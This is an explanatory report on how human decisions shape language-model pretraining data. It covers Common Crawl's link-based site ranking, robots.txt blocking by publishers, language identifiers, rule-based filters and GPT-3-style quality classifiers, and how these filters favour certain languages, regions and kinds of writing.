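# Human judgment in the data pipeline of language-model pretraining

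## What is unsupervised about pretraining, and what do people decide?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pretraining, which comes first and takes much longer, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and on judgments about which answers are better, which turns it into an assistant that holds a conversation and follows instructions. The model that pretraining produces is called the base model.

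Pretraining has long been called "unsupervised" because nobody labels the text with correct answers. But people do decide which text to include, what to discard, and how often the model trains on the rest.

### Where the labels come from

Models count text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for". A model might give the token "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually follows in the source text, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the text goes on with "all", the penalty is 0.82; if it goes on with "that", 2.53. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its forecasts, to bring the penalty down, and repeats this over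 trillions of tokens. The average penalty is the loss:

L = average, over text drawn from D, of −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

D is the training distribution, meaning the text the model sees, in the proportions it sees it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) put the loss from guessing uniformly at random at about 10.8 with their vocabulary. Their best model trained on unfiltered web text reached a loss of 3.37, equivalent to choosing among 29 equally likely tokens.

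Next-token prediction needs no annotators, because the text itself supplies the correct answer at every position. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore prefers the term "self-supervised" for training whose signal comes from the data rather than from human labels.

But the loss is an average over D, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in D, so whoever chooses D determines what counts as a correct prediction. Another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is "The professor said that he". Suppose that in some training set, the word after "The professor said that" is "he" 90% of the time and "she" 10% of the time. The best forecast for "he" is then 0.9. If a filter happened to remove pages until the split was even, the best forecast would be 0.5, even though nobody had labelled anything.

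Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues the same point for computer vision. A photographer centres an object in the frame, someone else picks the photograph for a dataset, and the model learns from both intentions without labels. Lao accepts the usual definition of "unsupervised" and asks only that researchers state the assumptions their data carry. He also grants that some regularities in images come from geometry and motion rather than human taste. This exception applies less to text, because a writer chose the words on a web page before any developer selected it.

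### The training distribution and the steps that produce it

Suppose a developer has n sources: web pages, computer code, scientific papers and so on. Then

D = a₁D₁ + a₂D₂ + … + aₙDₙ, with a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

Each Dₖ is one source after filtering, and each aₖ is a mixture weight, the share of training tokens that comes from that source. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes the weights in this form. A document that fails a filter appears zero times and has no effect on the loss. A document that passes appears once, and developers may repeat one they think especially good. Because the loss is an average over tokens, it splits the same way, into a₁L₁ + a₂L₂ + …, where Lₖ is the average loss on source k. Doubling a source's weight doubles how much a given improvement on that source lowers the total loss, but it also reduces the combined weight of the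 other sources.

Developers need not train on each kind of data in proportion to how much of it they have. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection reports that web pages in languages other than English made up 12% of the distinct tokens it had assembled for its model, but 5% of the tokens it trained on. Code made up 27% of the distinct tokens and 35% of the training tokens.

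*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public record of the order of the steps. It describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its training data along with its models. Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages.

| Step | What people settle | What remained of the web text in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and text extraction | Which crawls to use, up to what date, and which software strips out menus and code | 252.6 billion documents |
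| Rule-based filtering, including language identification | Banned sites, acceptable length, repetition and symbols, which languages stay | 38.8 billion |
| Deduplication | How alike two texts must be to count as copies, and which copy stays | 9.7 billion |
| Scoring by topic and quality | The list of topics, and the examples of good text | The same 9.7 billion, in 480 groups |
| Mixing | The share of each source and topic, and how often to repeat the best-scoring text | 3.15 billion, supplying 76% of training tokens |

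About one document in eighty from the original crawl reached the model. The most favoured pages appear up to seven times.

Mid-training is a short, late part of pretraining that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, after nearly 6 trillion in the earlier part of pretraining. Ordinary web pages dropped to about 27% of the mixture, and synthetic mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning made up much of the rest. Some of this material consists of instructions with model answers, so the boundary between mid-training and post-training is not sharp. Olmo 3 then went through a further stage of training on very long documents, followed by post-training.

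Other developers order these steps differently. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which, before deduplication, a classifier removes text that company policy prohibits. Reflection sorts pages into mathematics, code, science and the rest before it applies most of its filters, so that it can apply different rules to each subject. Its later steps kept 35% of the tokens in the mathematics group and under 7% of those in the general English group.

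### How much text survives

Nearly every filter ends with a threshold, a score that determines whether a page is kept. Mohri and colleagues measured how several standard thresholds affect one random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, using the filters behind DCLM-Baseline, a popular open dataset.

| Filter | Share of the sample's tokens left |
|---|---|
| English filter alone | 28.2% |
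| Repetition filter alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word filter alone | 50.4% |
| The full set of rules | 13% |
| The rules, then deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The English filter scores each document on how English it looks and drops those that score below a threshold. The repetition filter measures how many of a document's lines, paragraphs and phrases are duplicates. The stop-word filter keeps a document only if it contains at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight, including "the", "of" and "with". A quality classifier is a small model that scores how closely a page resembles text that the classifier's makers consider good.

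Each of the three single-filter figures applies to the whole sample, not to what an earlier filter left. If the three filters worked independently, together they would leave about 6% of the sample. The full set of rules, which includes these three and others, leaves 13%, so the filters must often remove the same pages. For example, a page in Turkish is likely to fail the English filter and will also fail the stop-word filter, which looks like a test of prose quality but partly tests for English too.

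Keeping only English text removes about 72% of the tokens before any judgment of page quality. The remaining rules remove more than half of the English text. Deduplication and the classifier then remove about five-sixths of what is left, leaving some 14 million of the original 670 million tokens, or about 2%. The share is smaller at full scale, where Mohri and colleagues put DCLM-Baseline at roughly 1% of Common Crawl. Sample size probably explains part of the gap, since a small random sample contains fewer duplicates for deduplication to find.

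These percentages don't show whether the discarded text was worth keeping. Much of Common Crawl is spam, menus and boilerplate. Mohri and colleagues then ran experiments to test what a model loses or gains without the filters.

### How judgment gets in

Sometimes people choose a source directly. The Olmo 3 developers wanted academic papers, so they pointed a crawler at academic sites and paper repositories and decided to give the resulting documents 13.6% of the training tokens.

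Developers also rely on judgments that people made for other purposes. Held recalls in a Stanford lecture, *Data, Data, and Data*, that OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three upvotes. The voters did not know they were grading training data. OpenAI then trained a filter for GPT-3 to keep pages resembling the GPT-2 set, so the votes indirectly shaped the selection of text that no Reddit user had seen. Google similarly relied on Wikipedia's editors for its earlier model BERT, taking English Wikipedia and a collection of books to be good and filtering neither.

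More recently, developers have begun to write the standard down as a prompt and have a language model read the documents. Reflection did this at two points. One model, working from a handwritten prompt for each subject, scored thousands of sample documents from 0 to 4, and staff used the scores to choose filtering rules. Another labelled several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, and Reflection trained its quality classifier on those labels. On a small test set that staff had picked by hand, the second model's agreement was 0.82 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is high, but the test set held only documents whose quality the staff considered unambiguous, so the result doesn't show how well the model judges pages on which reasonable readers would differ.

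People also exercise judgment when they choose benchmarks, though this is easier to miss because comparing scores looks like measurement. Developers usually compare options by ablation, changing one choice while keeping the rest fixed to see which model does better. Full-size models cost too much for this, so developers use proxy runs, which are small training runs that stand in for the large one. To set Olmo 3's mixture, Ettinger and colleagues trained many 30-million-parameter models on different blends and picked the blend with the best predicted average score on a set of tests. They had selected those tests to favour science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code, and the winning blend sharply raised the share of web pages about science and software. When they swapped in a test set that stressed question answering, or mathematics, or code, the procedure returned a different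 blend that did better at what the new tests measured.

Reflection's version has the same feature. The company trains models of increasing size with and without a proposed change, and estimates how much computing power the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss. It treats gains of about 5% or less as noise. But it measures loss on its own collections of code and web text, so a change that helped with, say, oral history would hardly register. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on training data for models that handle images and text, cites a case where the choice of test reversed the verdict. Restricting the data to English raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but damaged the model's understanding of other cultures and its performance for poorer groups. The evidence is second-hand and concerns images, so it illustrates the risk without showing how common it is in language models.

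Some judgments are inherited as defaults, and these are the hardest to dispute because a team can apply them for years without anyone on the team having decided anything. Many web pipelines begin with filters modelled on those for MassiveWeb, a corpus that DeepMind built for its 2021 model Gopher, and keep the original thresholds. Reflection checked what those thresholds would do to the technical web pages in its own final mixture. They would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of mathematics, code and science, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. Some loss was expected, since Reflection had chosen those pages by its own rules and any second set of rules would reject some of them, but that alone is unlikely to explain a loss of four-fifths. Rules about symbols or word length that suit a news article will wrongly reject pages of equations.

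### Three meanings of "model values"

Data choices of this sort could affect a model's values in three senses, which call for different measurements.

The plainest example is the stances a model expresses, meaning what its output favours or condemns when a prompt raises a contested question. A researcher can measure these directly in a base model. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify a sentence by comparing the probabilities a model gives to "positive" and "negative" as the next word, and the same comparison works for "agree" and "disagree" after a political statement.

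Representation is a separate question of whose language and knowledge the model has absorbed. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's loss or accuracy on text from different places, dialects and groups. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that when Wikipedia is the standard of good text, the filter mostly keeps Standard American English, in the third person and in a neutral, semi-formal register. A model trained on the filtered text might express no objectionable opinion and still handle the way many people write poorly.

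The last sense is conduct in the role of an AI assistant. Developers usually set that role with a system prompt, a text placed before the user's words that describes the part the model should play. Researchers then test how the model behaves in that role, such as whether it deceives a user to finish a task or helps with a harmful request. Post-training works on this conduct directly, so researchers have to test the finished assistant to find out whether an effect of pretraining data on a base model's stances carries over.

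## Who decides which web pages are collected?

Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, collects the web pages used to train most openly documented language models, and later filtering cannot recover pages that were never collected. It releases a new archive about once a month, and the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. Its crawler, the program that fetches pages and follows the links on them, chooses from a "frontier" of candidates that Common Crawl (2025) put at over 1 trillion pages. A month's crawl therefore collects about 0.2% of the candidates.

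The baseline account of how Common Crawl picks that fraction is Baack's 2024 paper, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. Baack interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023, for about 40 minutes each, and read its mailing list, website and slides. The account therefore rests mostly on how the staff describe their own work.

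### How the crawler ranks sites

Common Crawl used to rely on lists of addresses that other companies donated. As the donations dwindled, its engineers automated the choice of addresses, and since 2017 that choice has depended almost entirely on how well linked a site is. The crawler works from a database that held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, each with a score and the date of the last attempt to fetch it. Every month the software raises the scores of addresses that are new or that it has not visited for a while, then favours the highest scores, with no fixed minimum score, until it has filled the month's quota.

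The underlying score is the site's harmonic centrality. For a site x,

H(x) = sum, over every other site y, of 1/d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to x adds nothing.

Suppose the web consisted of five sites. A newspaper, a blog and a new site all link to an encyclopedia. The encyclopedia links to the newspaper, and a Gujarati forum links to the blog.

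| Site | Incoming links | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Newspaper | 1 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 | 2.33 |
| Blog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gujarati forum | 0 | none | 0 |
| New site | 0 | none | 0 |

The newspaper and the blog have one incoming link each, but the newspaper scores more than twice as high because its link comes from a site that the others can reach. The forum and the new site link to other sites, but this doesn't raise their own scores. A single link from the encyclopedia would raise the forum's score from 0 to 2.5.

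The scoring favours older sites, which have had longer to attract links. The bonus for new addresses does little to offset this, because every page inherits the score of its domain. A new article on an old newspaper's site gets both the newspaper's score and the bonus, while the first article on a new site gets only the bonus.

The score also favours sites in widely used languages. If a community of 1,000 sites linked only to one another, none of them could score above 999. An English site that a million others could reach in three steps would score over 300,000. Real language communities are less isolated, so the actual gap is smaller, but it still favours widely used languages. Baack adds that English is also favoured because Common Crawl's machines are in the United States, so multilingual websites tend to serve them the English version by default.

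The ranking is also partly circular, because Common Crawl can count only the links on pages it has fetched. It builds each published link graph from three monthly crawls. The graph for December 2025 to February 2026 had 5.4 billion links between domains, and the graph for June to August 2026 had 2.5 billion, though the number of domains fell by only 11%. The web is unlikely to have lost half its links in six months, so much of the drop probably comes from how Common Crawl crawls the web or builds the graph.

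Highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in Common Crawl's page counts, according to its statistics page, because the crawler obeys site owners' restrictions and avoids overloading their servers. Even for Wikipedia, the crawl includes only a sample of articles.

### What the staff decide by hand

Common Crawl's director told Baack that the organisation prefers not to curate, since a researcher measuring hate speech needs it in the data. The organisation makes an exception for spam. Staff monitor the crawl and intervene because networks of junk pages can trap a crawler and software doesn't reliably detect them.

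The size of the crawl is also a matter of judgment. The director explained that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in "more junk". That is probably true on average, but a page may rank low because it has few links, and it may have few links because it is in a small language or from a poor region rather than because it is junk.

Some of this has changed since the interviews. Baack notes that Common Crawl, which had a single employee around the time of GPT-3, has raised money and hired more staff. In the June 2026 update *Common Crawl Foundation*, its executive director, Skrenta (2026), wrote that the dataset should represent the open web's languages, communities and cultures. Since October 2024, volunteers have suggested starting points for the crawler in languages other than English. Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, reported 266 contributions from 67 people,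 which added over 4,700 addresses. Each address may lead to many more pages, but the additions are very few compared with a crawl of 2 billion pages, and the link-based ranking still determines most of what the crawler collects next.

### What a monthly crawl keeps and loses

Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who all work at Common Crawl, tried to measure how much turns over between crawls. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, they recorded which domains appeared in each of 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025.

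Their model treats the domains that the crawler might fetch as balls in an urn. Each crawl draws a fraction c of them. Between crawls a fraction α survives, and new domains replace the rest. If every domain had the same chance of being drawn, the share of one crawl's domains that turn up again t crawls later would be

c × αᵗ

The same two numbers predict how fast the running total of distinct domains should grow, which gives a check. Paris and colleagues fitted c and α to each pattern separately, and the answers disagreed. The overlap between crawls implied that domains last a long time, while the growth of the total implied rapid turnover. They therefore divided the urn into a permanent core, a fraction κ that every crawl captures, and a changing remainder:

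κ + (1 − κ) × c × αᵗ

Both patterns then give a κ of about 0.4, meaning that roughly 40% of the domains in the pool behave as if every crawl includes them, while the others appear in some crawls but not in others. With c at about 0.78, the core makes up around half of any single crawl. Some disagreement over c remained, which suggests that sites at the far edge of the pool are less likely to be crawled than the average implies.

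The 0.78 measures coverage of the crawler's own pool, not of the web, and a site that no fetched page links to may never enter that pool. The study also counts domains, so a newspaper counts as present whether the crawler took ten of its articles or ten thousand. When Paris and colleagues applied the method to individual pages in an archive of German academic websites, the core was only about 6%. A different crawler built that archive, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but rapid changes in which pages are selected can easily go unnoticed when the list of sites is stable.

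Common Crawl's monthly figures give a rougher measure of the share of pages its crawler revisits. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 0.7 billion of that month's 2.14 billion addresses were new, so the crawler had visited about two-thirds of them before. The crawl engineer had told Baack that around half were revisits. One month is thin evidence of a trend, but it gives no sign that the share of new pages is growing.

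A page missing from one crawl may still be in the archive. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. A developer who uses only a few recent crawls will therefore miss many stable pages that older crawls contain.

### Which languages get in

Baack reported that most of the content was in English, but the English filter that Mohri and colleagues tested kept less than a third of the tokens, so the English share depends heavily on how one counts.

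Whether English is overrepresented also depends on the baseline. W3Techs (2026) surveys websites and finds that 49.7% of those whose language it knows use English. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) counts pages on the million most visited sites, tries to allow for sites that publish in several languages, and puts English at 22%. A training corpus that is just over half English would be close to the web's share of English by the first measure and more than double it by the second.

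Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated analysis of Common Crawl's official statistics for August 2026, lists 122 languages that each account for under 0.1% of pages. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, accounts for 0.0127%, or about 270,000 pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, for 0.0046%, or about 100,000. The shares of Cherokee, Kashmiri and Swati round to zero.

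Gujarati speakers are about 0.8% of the world's population, but their language's share of the crawl is some sixty times smaller. The crawler can't be the only cause of this gap, because people also publish less on the web in Gujarati than in English. The counts also depend on software that sometimes misidentifies a page's language.

### Site owners who refuse

A site owner can ask crawlers to stay out through robots.txt, a file at a fixed address on the site that names crawlers and lists what each may fetch. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys it. The owner can also set the server to return an error to any visitor that gives a crawler's name. Some owners do this through a content-delivery network, a company whose machines deliver a site's pages to its visitors.

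AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covers the top 10,000 sites in a popularity ranking. Of the 6,368 sites whose robots.txt file AnswerIndex could read, 17.8% blocked CCBot and 16.8% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. Another 715 sites denied access to the file. AnswerIndex first counted these as blocking all crawlers, which gave 26.1% for CCBot. It later excluded them because the technical standard treats an unavailable file as permission to crawl. The lower figure is correct for robots.txt, but a server that denies access to the file may well deny access to the pages too.

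Other surveys use broader criteria and find more refusals. Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* (2026) counted sites that bar at least one of eight training crawlers. The share was 29.3% in a mostly American sample, 20.2% in Mexico and 13.2% in Canada. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reports the highest figure in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, finding that nearly four in ten top sites block AI crawlers.

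Counts based on robots.txt files also miss much of the blocking done by servers. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) sent requests to news sites under the names of AI crawlers. Among sites with a good record for accuracy, 16.9% refused both Anthropic crawler names, and fewer than half of those had a matching rule in robots.txt. Some refusals may be accidental, because site owners sometimes block crawlers without knowing it (Fox, 2026, *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*). Other sites block crawlers deliberately. Reuters and Time now refuse every AI crawler except those on an approved list (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*).

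Neither method affects pages that Common Crawl has already archived. Common Crawl publishes a registry of owners who have sent legal requests to opt out, including the BBC, the *Guardian* and the Associated Press. In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body, complains that some members asked for removal over two and a half years earlier "to no avail", and that the registry includes no instruction to users of the archive to avoid the listed sites' content. Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) quotes Skrenta's reply to such criticism, which is that Common Crawl starts removal promptly and never described the process as instantaneous or complete.

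A developer can apply a website's refusal to be crawled to pages collected before the site refused. For Apertus, an openly documented language model, the developers collected robots.txt files as of January 2025 and applied them to crawls going back to 2013, deleting everything the files barred (*Apertus*, 2025). They kept the text from sites where they could find no file.

### Whose voices remain

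Reputable news sites bar AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,179 reputable sites with 493 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler in their robots.txt files, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023. Popularity may explain part of the difference, since better-known sites have more staff to manage crawler access.

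Newspaper owners also have more say in the decision than newsrooms do. The News Media Alliance's letter lists domains to add to the registry, and the entry for USA Today's parent company alone includes more than a hundred local papers. One corporate decision can therefore remove a region's reporting from future crawls.

Robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers have so far had a modest effect on the text developers train on. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a popular dataset of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl, and removed every site whose robots.txt barred AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the dataset's tokens by 8%. The shares of news articles and science pages fell and that of personal blogs rose, while most other categories hardly changed.

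Fan and colleagues then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of each version. Across ten standard tests, the model trained on the full data averaged 42.5, and the model trained without sites that had refused collection averaged 42.8. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6. The model trained without the refusing sites did worse than the full-data model on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead. In a separate experiment, leaving out medical publishers that had refused also reduced medical knowledge.

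Copying explains part of this resilience. Passages matching *New York Times* articles were still about three-quarters as common after the filtering, mostly because other sites had republished them, so the newspaper's facts and phrasing remain in the data despite its refusal. The tests also measure knowledge and reasoning, so they can't show whether a model trained with less professional news and more personal blogging would express different stances, which is the effect one would most expect from a change in who wrote the training text.

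### From web page to text

A fetched page is mostly code, so software has to extract the text before training. The software's designers decide whether that text includes menus, captions, tables and readers' comments. An extractor that looks for long paragraphs will keep a newspaper column but may drop the comments below it. It may also drop forum posts, even though they are the page's main content.

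Common Crawl publishes both raw pages and the text it extracts from them, but many developers use other software to extract text from the raw pages themselves. For August 2026, the compressed raw archive was 84.78 tebibytes and the extracted text was 5.84 tebibytes, about 7% as large. Most of the difference is presumably code and layout rather than lost prose, but it gives an idea of how much the extractor has to discard. Size limits also remove text. Common Crawl cut off pages after one mebibyte until March 2025, and has cut them off after five mebibytes since then.

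### The crawlers that large developers run

According to Baack, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI collect web pages with their own crawlers. Outsiders know these crawlers mainly by the names they send to websites and by whether they obey robots.txt. Fox reports that robots.txt works for crawlers that gather training data or build a search index, but that most programs that fetch a page because a user has just asked for it ignore the file. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, describes one of these user-prompted programs reaching sites that had barred it. This does not show that OpenAI trains on those pages. Fox also reports that a shared way to refuse training through robots.txt is due in early 2027, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are backing it.

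Developers may also acquire pages that somebody else crawled. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* describes a case in which the *New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers accuse the company Brave of selling scraped news to leading AI developers as training data. If the allegation is true, a publisher's pages could end up in developers' corpora even if the publisher blocks every developer's crawler.

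Much less is public about how the large developers choose pages. Baack found that leading companies increasingly disclose nothing about their pretraining data, so outsiders can't tell where a company's crawler starts, how it ranks sites, how many pages it takes from each or how its mix of languages compares with Common Crawl's. A site owner can see in the server's logs which crawlers visited and what they fetched, but not whether those pages went into a training set.

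## What counts as good text, and whose writing passes the test?

After extracting the text of a crawled page, developers of an English-language model usually run it through an English filter and a set of hand-written rules. Many then apply a quality classifier, which compares the page with a reference corpus of text that the classifier's makers picked as examples of good writing. These tests remove a lot of junk, but they also remove ordinary writing, and more of it from some people than from others.

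### Is the page in English?

Developers use different language identifiers and cutoffs to score and filter pages by how English they look. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists the tools and cutoffs used for several well-known corpora and models, and *GneissWeb* (2025) gives the cutoff for FineWeb, a large open dataset of web pages.

| Language identifier | Cutoff | Where developers used it |
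|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.50 | CCNet, LLaMA |
| fastText | 0.65 | RefinedWeb, FineWeb |
| CLD2 | 0.50 | The Pile |
| CLD3 | 0.70 | Multilingual C4 |
| langdetect | 0.99 | C4 |

The tools compute their scores differently, so 0.99 on langdetect isn't necessarily stricter than 0.70 on CLD3. The two fastText cutoffs can be compared, though. A page that scored 0.6 would have passed the language filter for LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, but not the one for FineWeb.

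To find out whose pages fail, Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the site's creators describe themselves. The researchers used software to extract the creators' interests, occupations and locations from those pages. They then ran ten filters, four of which were language identifiers, on one other random page from each site.

The language identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because developers usually score a page as a whole, which causes trouble when it contains two languages. Lucy and colleagues scored the paragraphs separately and found that regions with low English scores had more paragraphs that the tools did not classify as English. Some of these were in Chinese, Polish or Spanish, on pages that also had English text. Others were in English, but the tools misclassified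 them because they contained names of people, places and products.

Subject matter explains some of the gap, since 29% of the East Asian sites fell into a single low-scoring cluster about equipment. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four tools after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. The true gap may well be wider, because they started with pages that fastText scored above 0.5, so the English pages it misclassified most badly were missing from the sample.

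### Rules about length, repetition and symbols

The most widely copied rules are the ones DeepMind wrote for Gopher. They require a page to have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of three to ten characters. At least 80% of the words must contain a letter, and the page may have at most one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words. A page fails if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or if it lacks common English words such as "the" and "with". A 40-word poem is too short to pass. A parts catalogue may fail because it is mostly numbers, and a song may fail because its chorus repeats.

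*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) lists the rules for Google's older C4 corpus, which are of a different kind. They drop every line that has fewer than five words or doesn't end in punctuation, and every page with fewer than three sentences. FineWeb's makers applied both Gopher's rules and C4's, except the requirement that lines end in punctuation. Anyone who trains on FineWeb therefore relies on two companies' judgments of what a page should look like.

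In the website study, Gopher's rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% of pages from sites about law. They removed 42% of pages by jewellery designers and 16% by counsellors. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from the fashion and online-shop clusters. Those with low English scores were mostly lists of product names or specifications, and many had probably relied on pictures to make sense to visitors, which a text filter doesn't take into account.

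Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', and the other filters also tended to remove a larger share of organisations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay editors. But organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with fewer of the required common words, so a personal blog in full sentences is more likely to pass these filters than a company's product page.

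### How GPT-3's classifier chose pages

Rules can reject a page for its form, but they don't compare it with good writing. To make that comparison for GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier. Its positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2, and its negative examples were a random sample of unfiltered Common Crawl. Nobody had judged the negative pages to be bad, and some were presumably newspaper articles or encyclopedia entries.

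The classifier gave every page a score s between 0 and 1. OpenAI then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if

pareto(9) > 1 − s

The chance that such a draw exceeds a value x is (1 + x)⁻⁹. Substituting 1 − s for x gives the chance of keeping a page:

P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
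|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The randomness let in some pages unlike anything in the reference corpus. Even so, a page that scored 0.9 was nearly 140 times as likely to be kept as one that scored 0.1, so anything that shifted a page's score could greatly change its chances.

### Whose school newspaper sounds like Wikipedia?

Two years later, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, using open substitutes for the data OpenAI had not released. Their version told the two piles apart about 92% of the time. They already had reasons to doubt that the positive pile represented people in general. In an open copy of GPT-2's training set, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the biggest suppliers were British and American news outlets such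 as the BBC and the *Guardian*.

They ran the classifier on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, published between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers suit this purpose because they share a genre and each school's location links its paper to census data.

Topic affected scores the most. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, while doubling its length raised it by 9.

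Gururangan and colleagues then averaged the scores by school and estimated how much each feature of a school and its area mattered with the others held constant. Their estimates imply these differences:

| Difference between two schools | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +6.9 points |
| 60% of local adults have degrees instead of 20% | +2.4 points |
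| Local homes worth four times as much | +2.0 points |
| Four times as many students | +1.2 points |

These add up to 12.5 points, a difference that GPT-3's rule would magnify. Raising a score from 0.30 to 0.425 would increase the chance of keeping an article from 0.8% to 1.7%, so an article from the better-placed school would be about twice as likely to reach the model.

These factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so a rural student's article could easily outscore a city student's. The sample also covers only schools that used one website template. The study shows that the filter favors writing from wealthier, more urban and more educated places, but it doesn't measure how strongly the filter does so across the web.

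The tilt would be defensible if the score tracked something readers value, and Gururangan and colleagues compared it with three measures of quality. News outlets with good and bad records for factual accuracy got similar scores, with no statistically significant difference. On essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, the classifier's scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Middling essays scored about 0.06 on the baseline question and about 0.74 on whether advertisements oversell products. GPT-3's rule would keep roughly 0.3% of pages that score 0.06 and 12% of pages that score 0.74. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and novels, and even below amateur fan fiction.

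Gururangan and colleagues point out that accuracy ratings, exam marks and literary prizes have their own biases. But if the score measured quality in any ordinary sense, it should have agreed reasonably well with at least one of them.

### Which topics and occupations pass

Lucy and colleagues' website study included four classifiers that differed only in their reference corpus, so comparing them shows the effect of that choice. For each classifier, the researchers simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages and, separately, keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. Under the first policy, a topic would lose 10% of its pages if the classifier had no bias for or against it.

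| Reference corpus | Hit hardest when the bottom tenth goes | Does best when only the top tenth stays |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | Homes (21% removed); home inspectors (33%) | News and media (27% kept); correspondents (38%) |
| Reddit-linked pages alone | Real estate (20%); home inspectors (31%) | News and media (32%); game developers (43%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Personal blogs (21%); quilters (25%) | News and media (28%); correspondents (32%) |
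| Wikipedia alone | Cleaning services (22%); wedding planners (21%) | Research and universities (26%); laureates (35%) |

The results seem to reflect what each corpus contains. Reddit users link to software and games, so the Reddit classifier rates writing by game developers highly. Wikipedia has many articles on science and the performing arts, and the Wikipedia classifier favors writing by sopranos and composers.

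In all four cases, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, though the relationship was small. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. Pages in favoured occupations scored higher when they used more of the occupation's own vocabulary, but pages in low-scoring occupations that did so scored the same or lower. A model trained on the pages that pass these filters might therefore learn less about how home inspectors talk about roofs than about how critics talk about opera.

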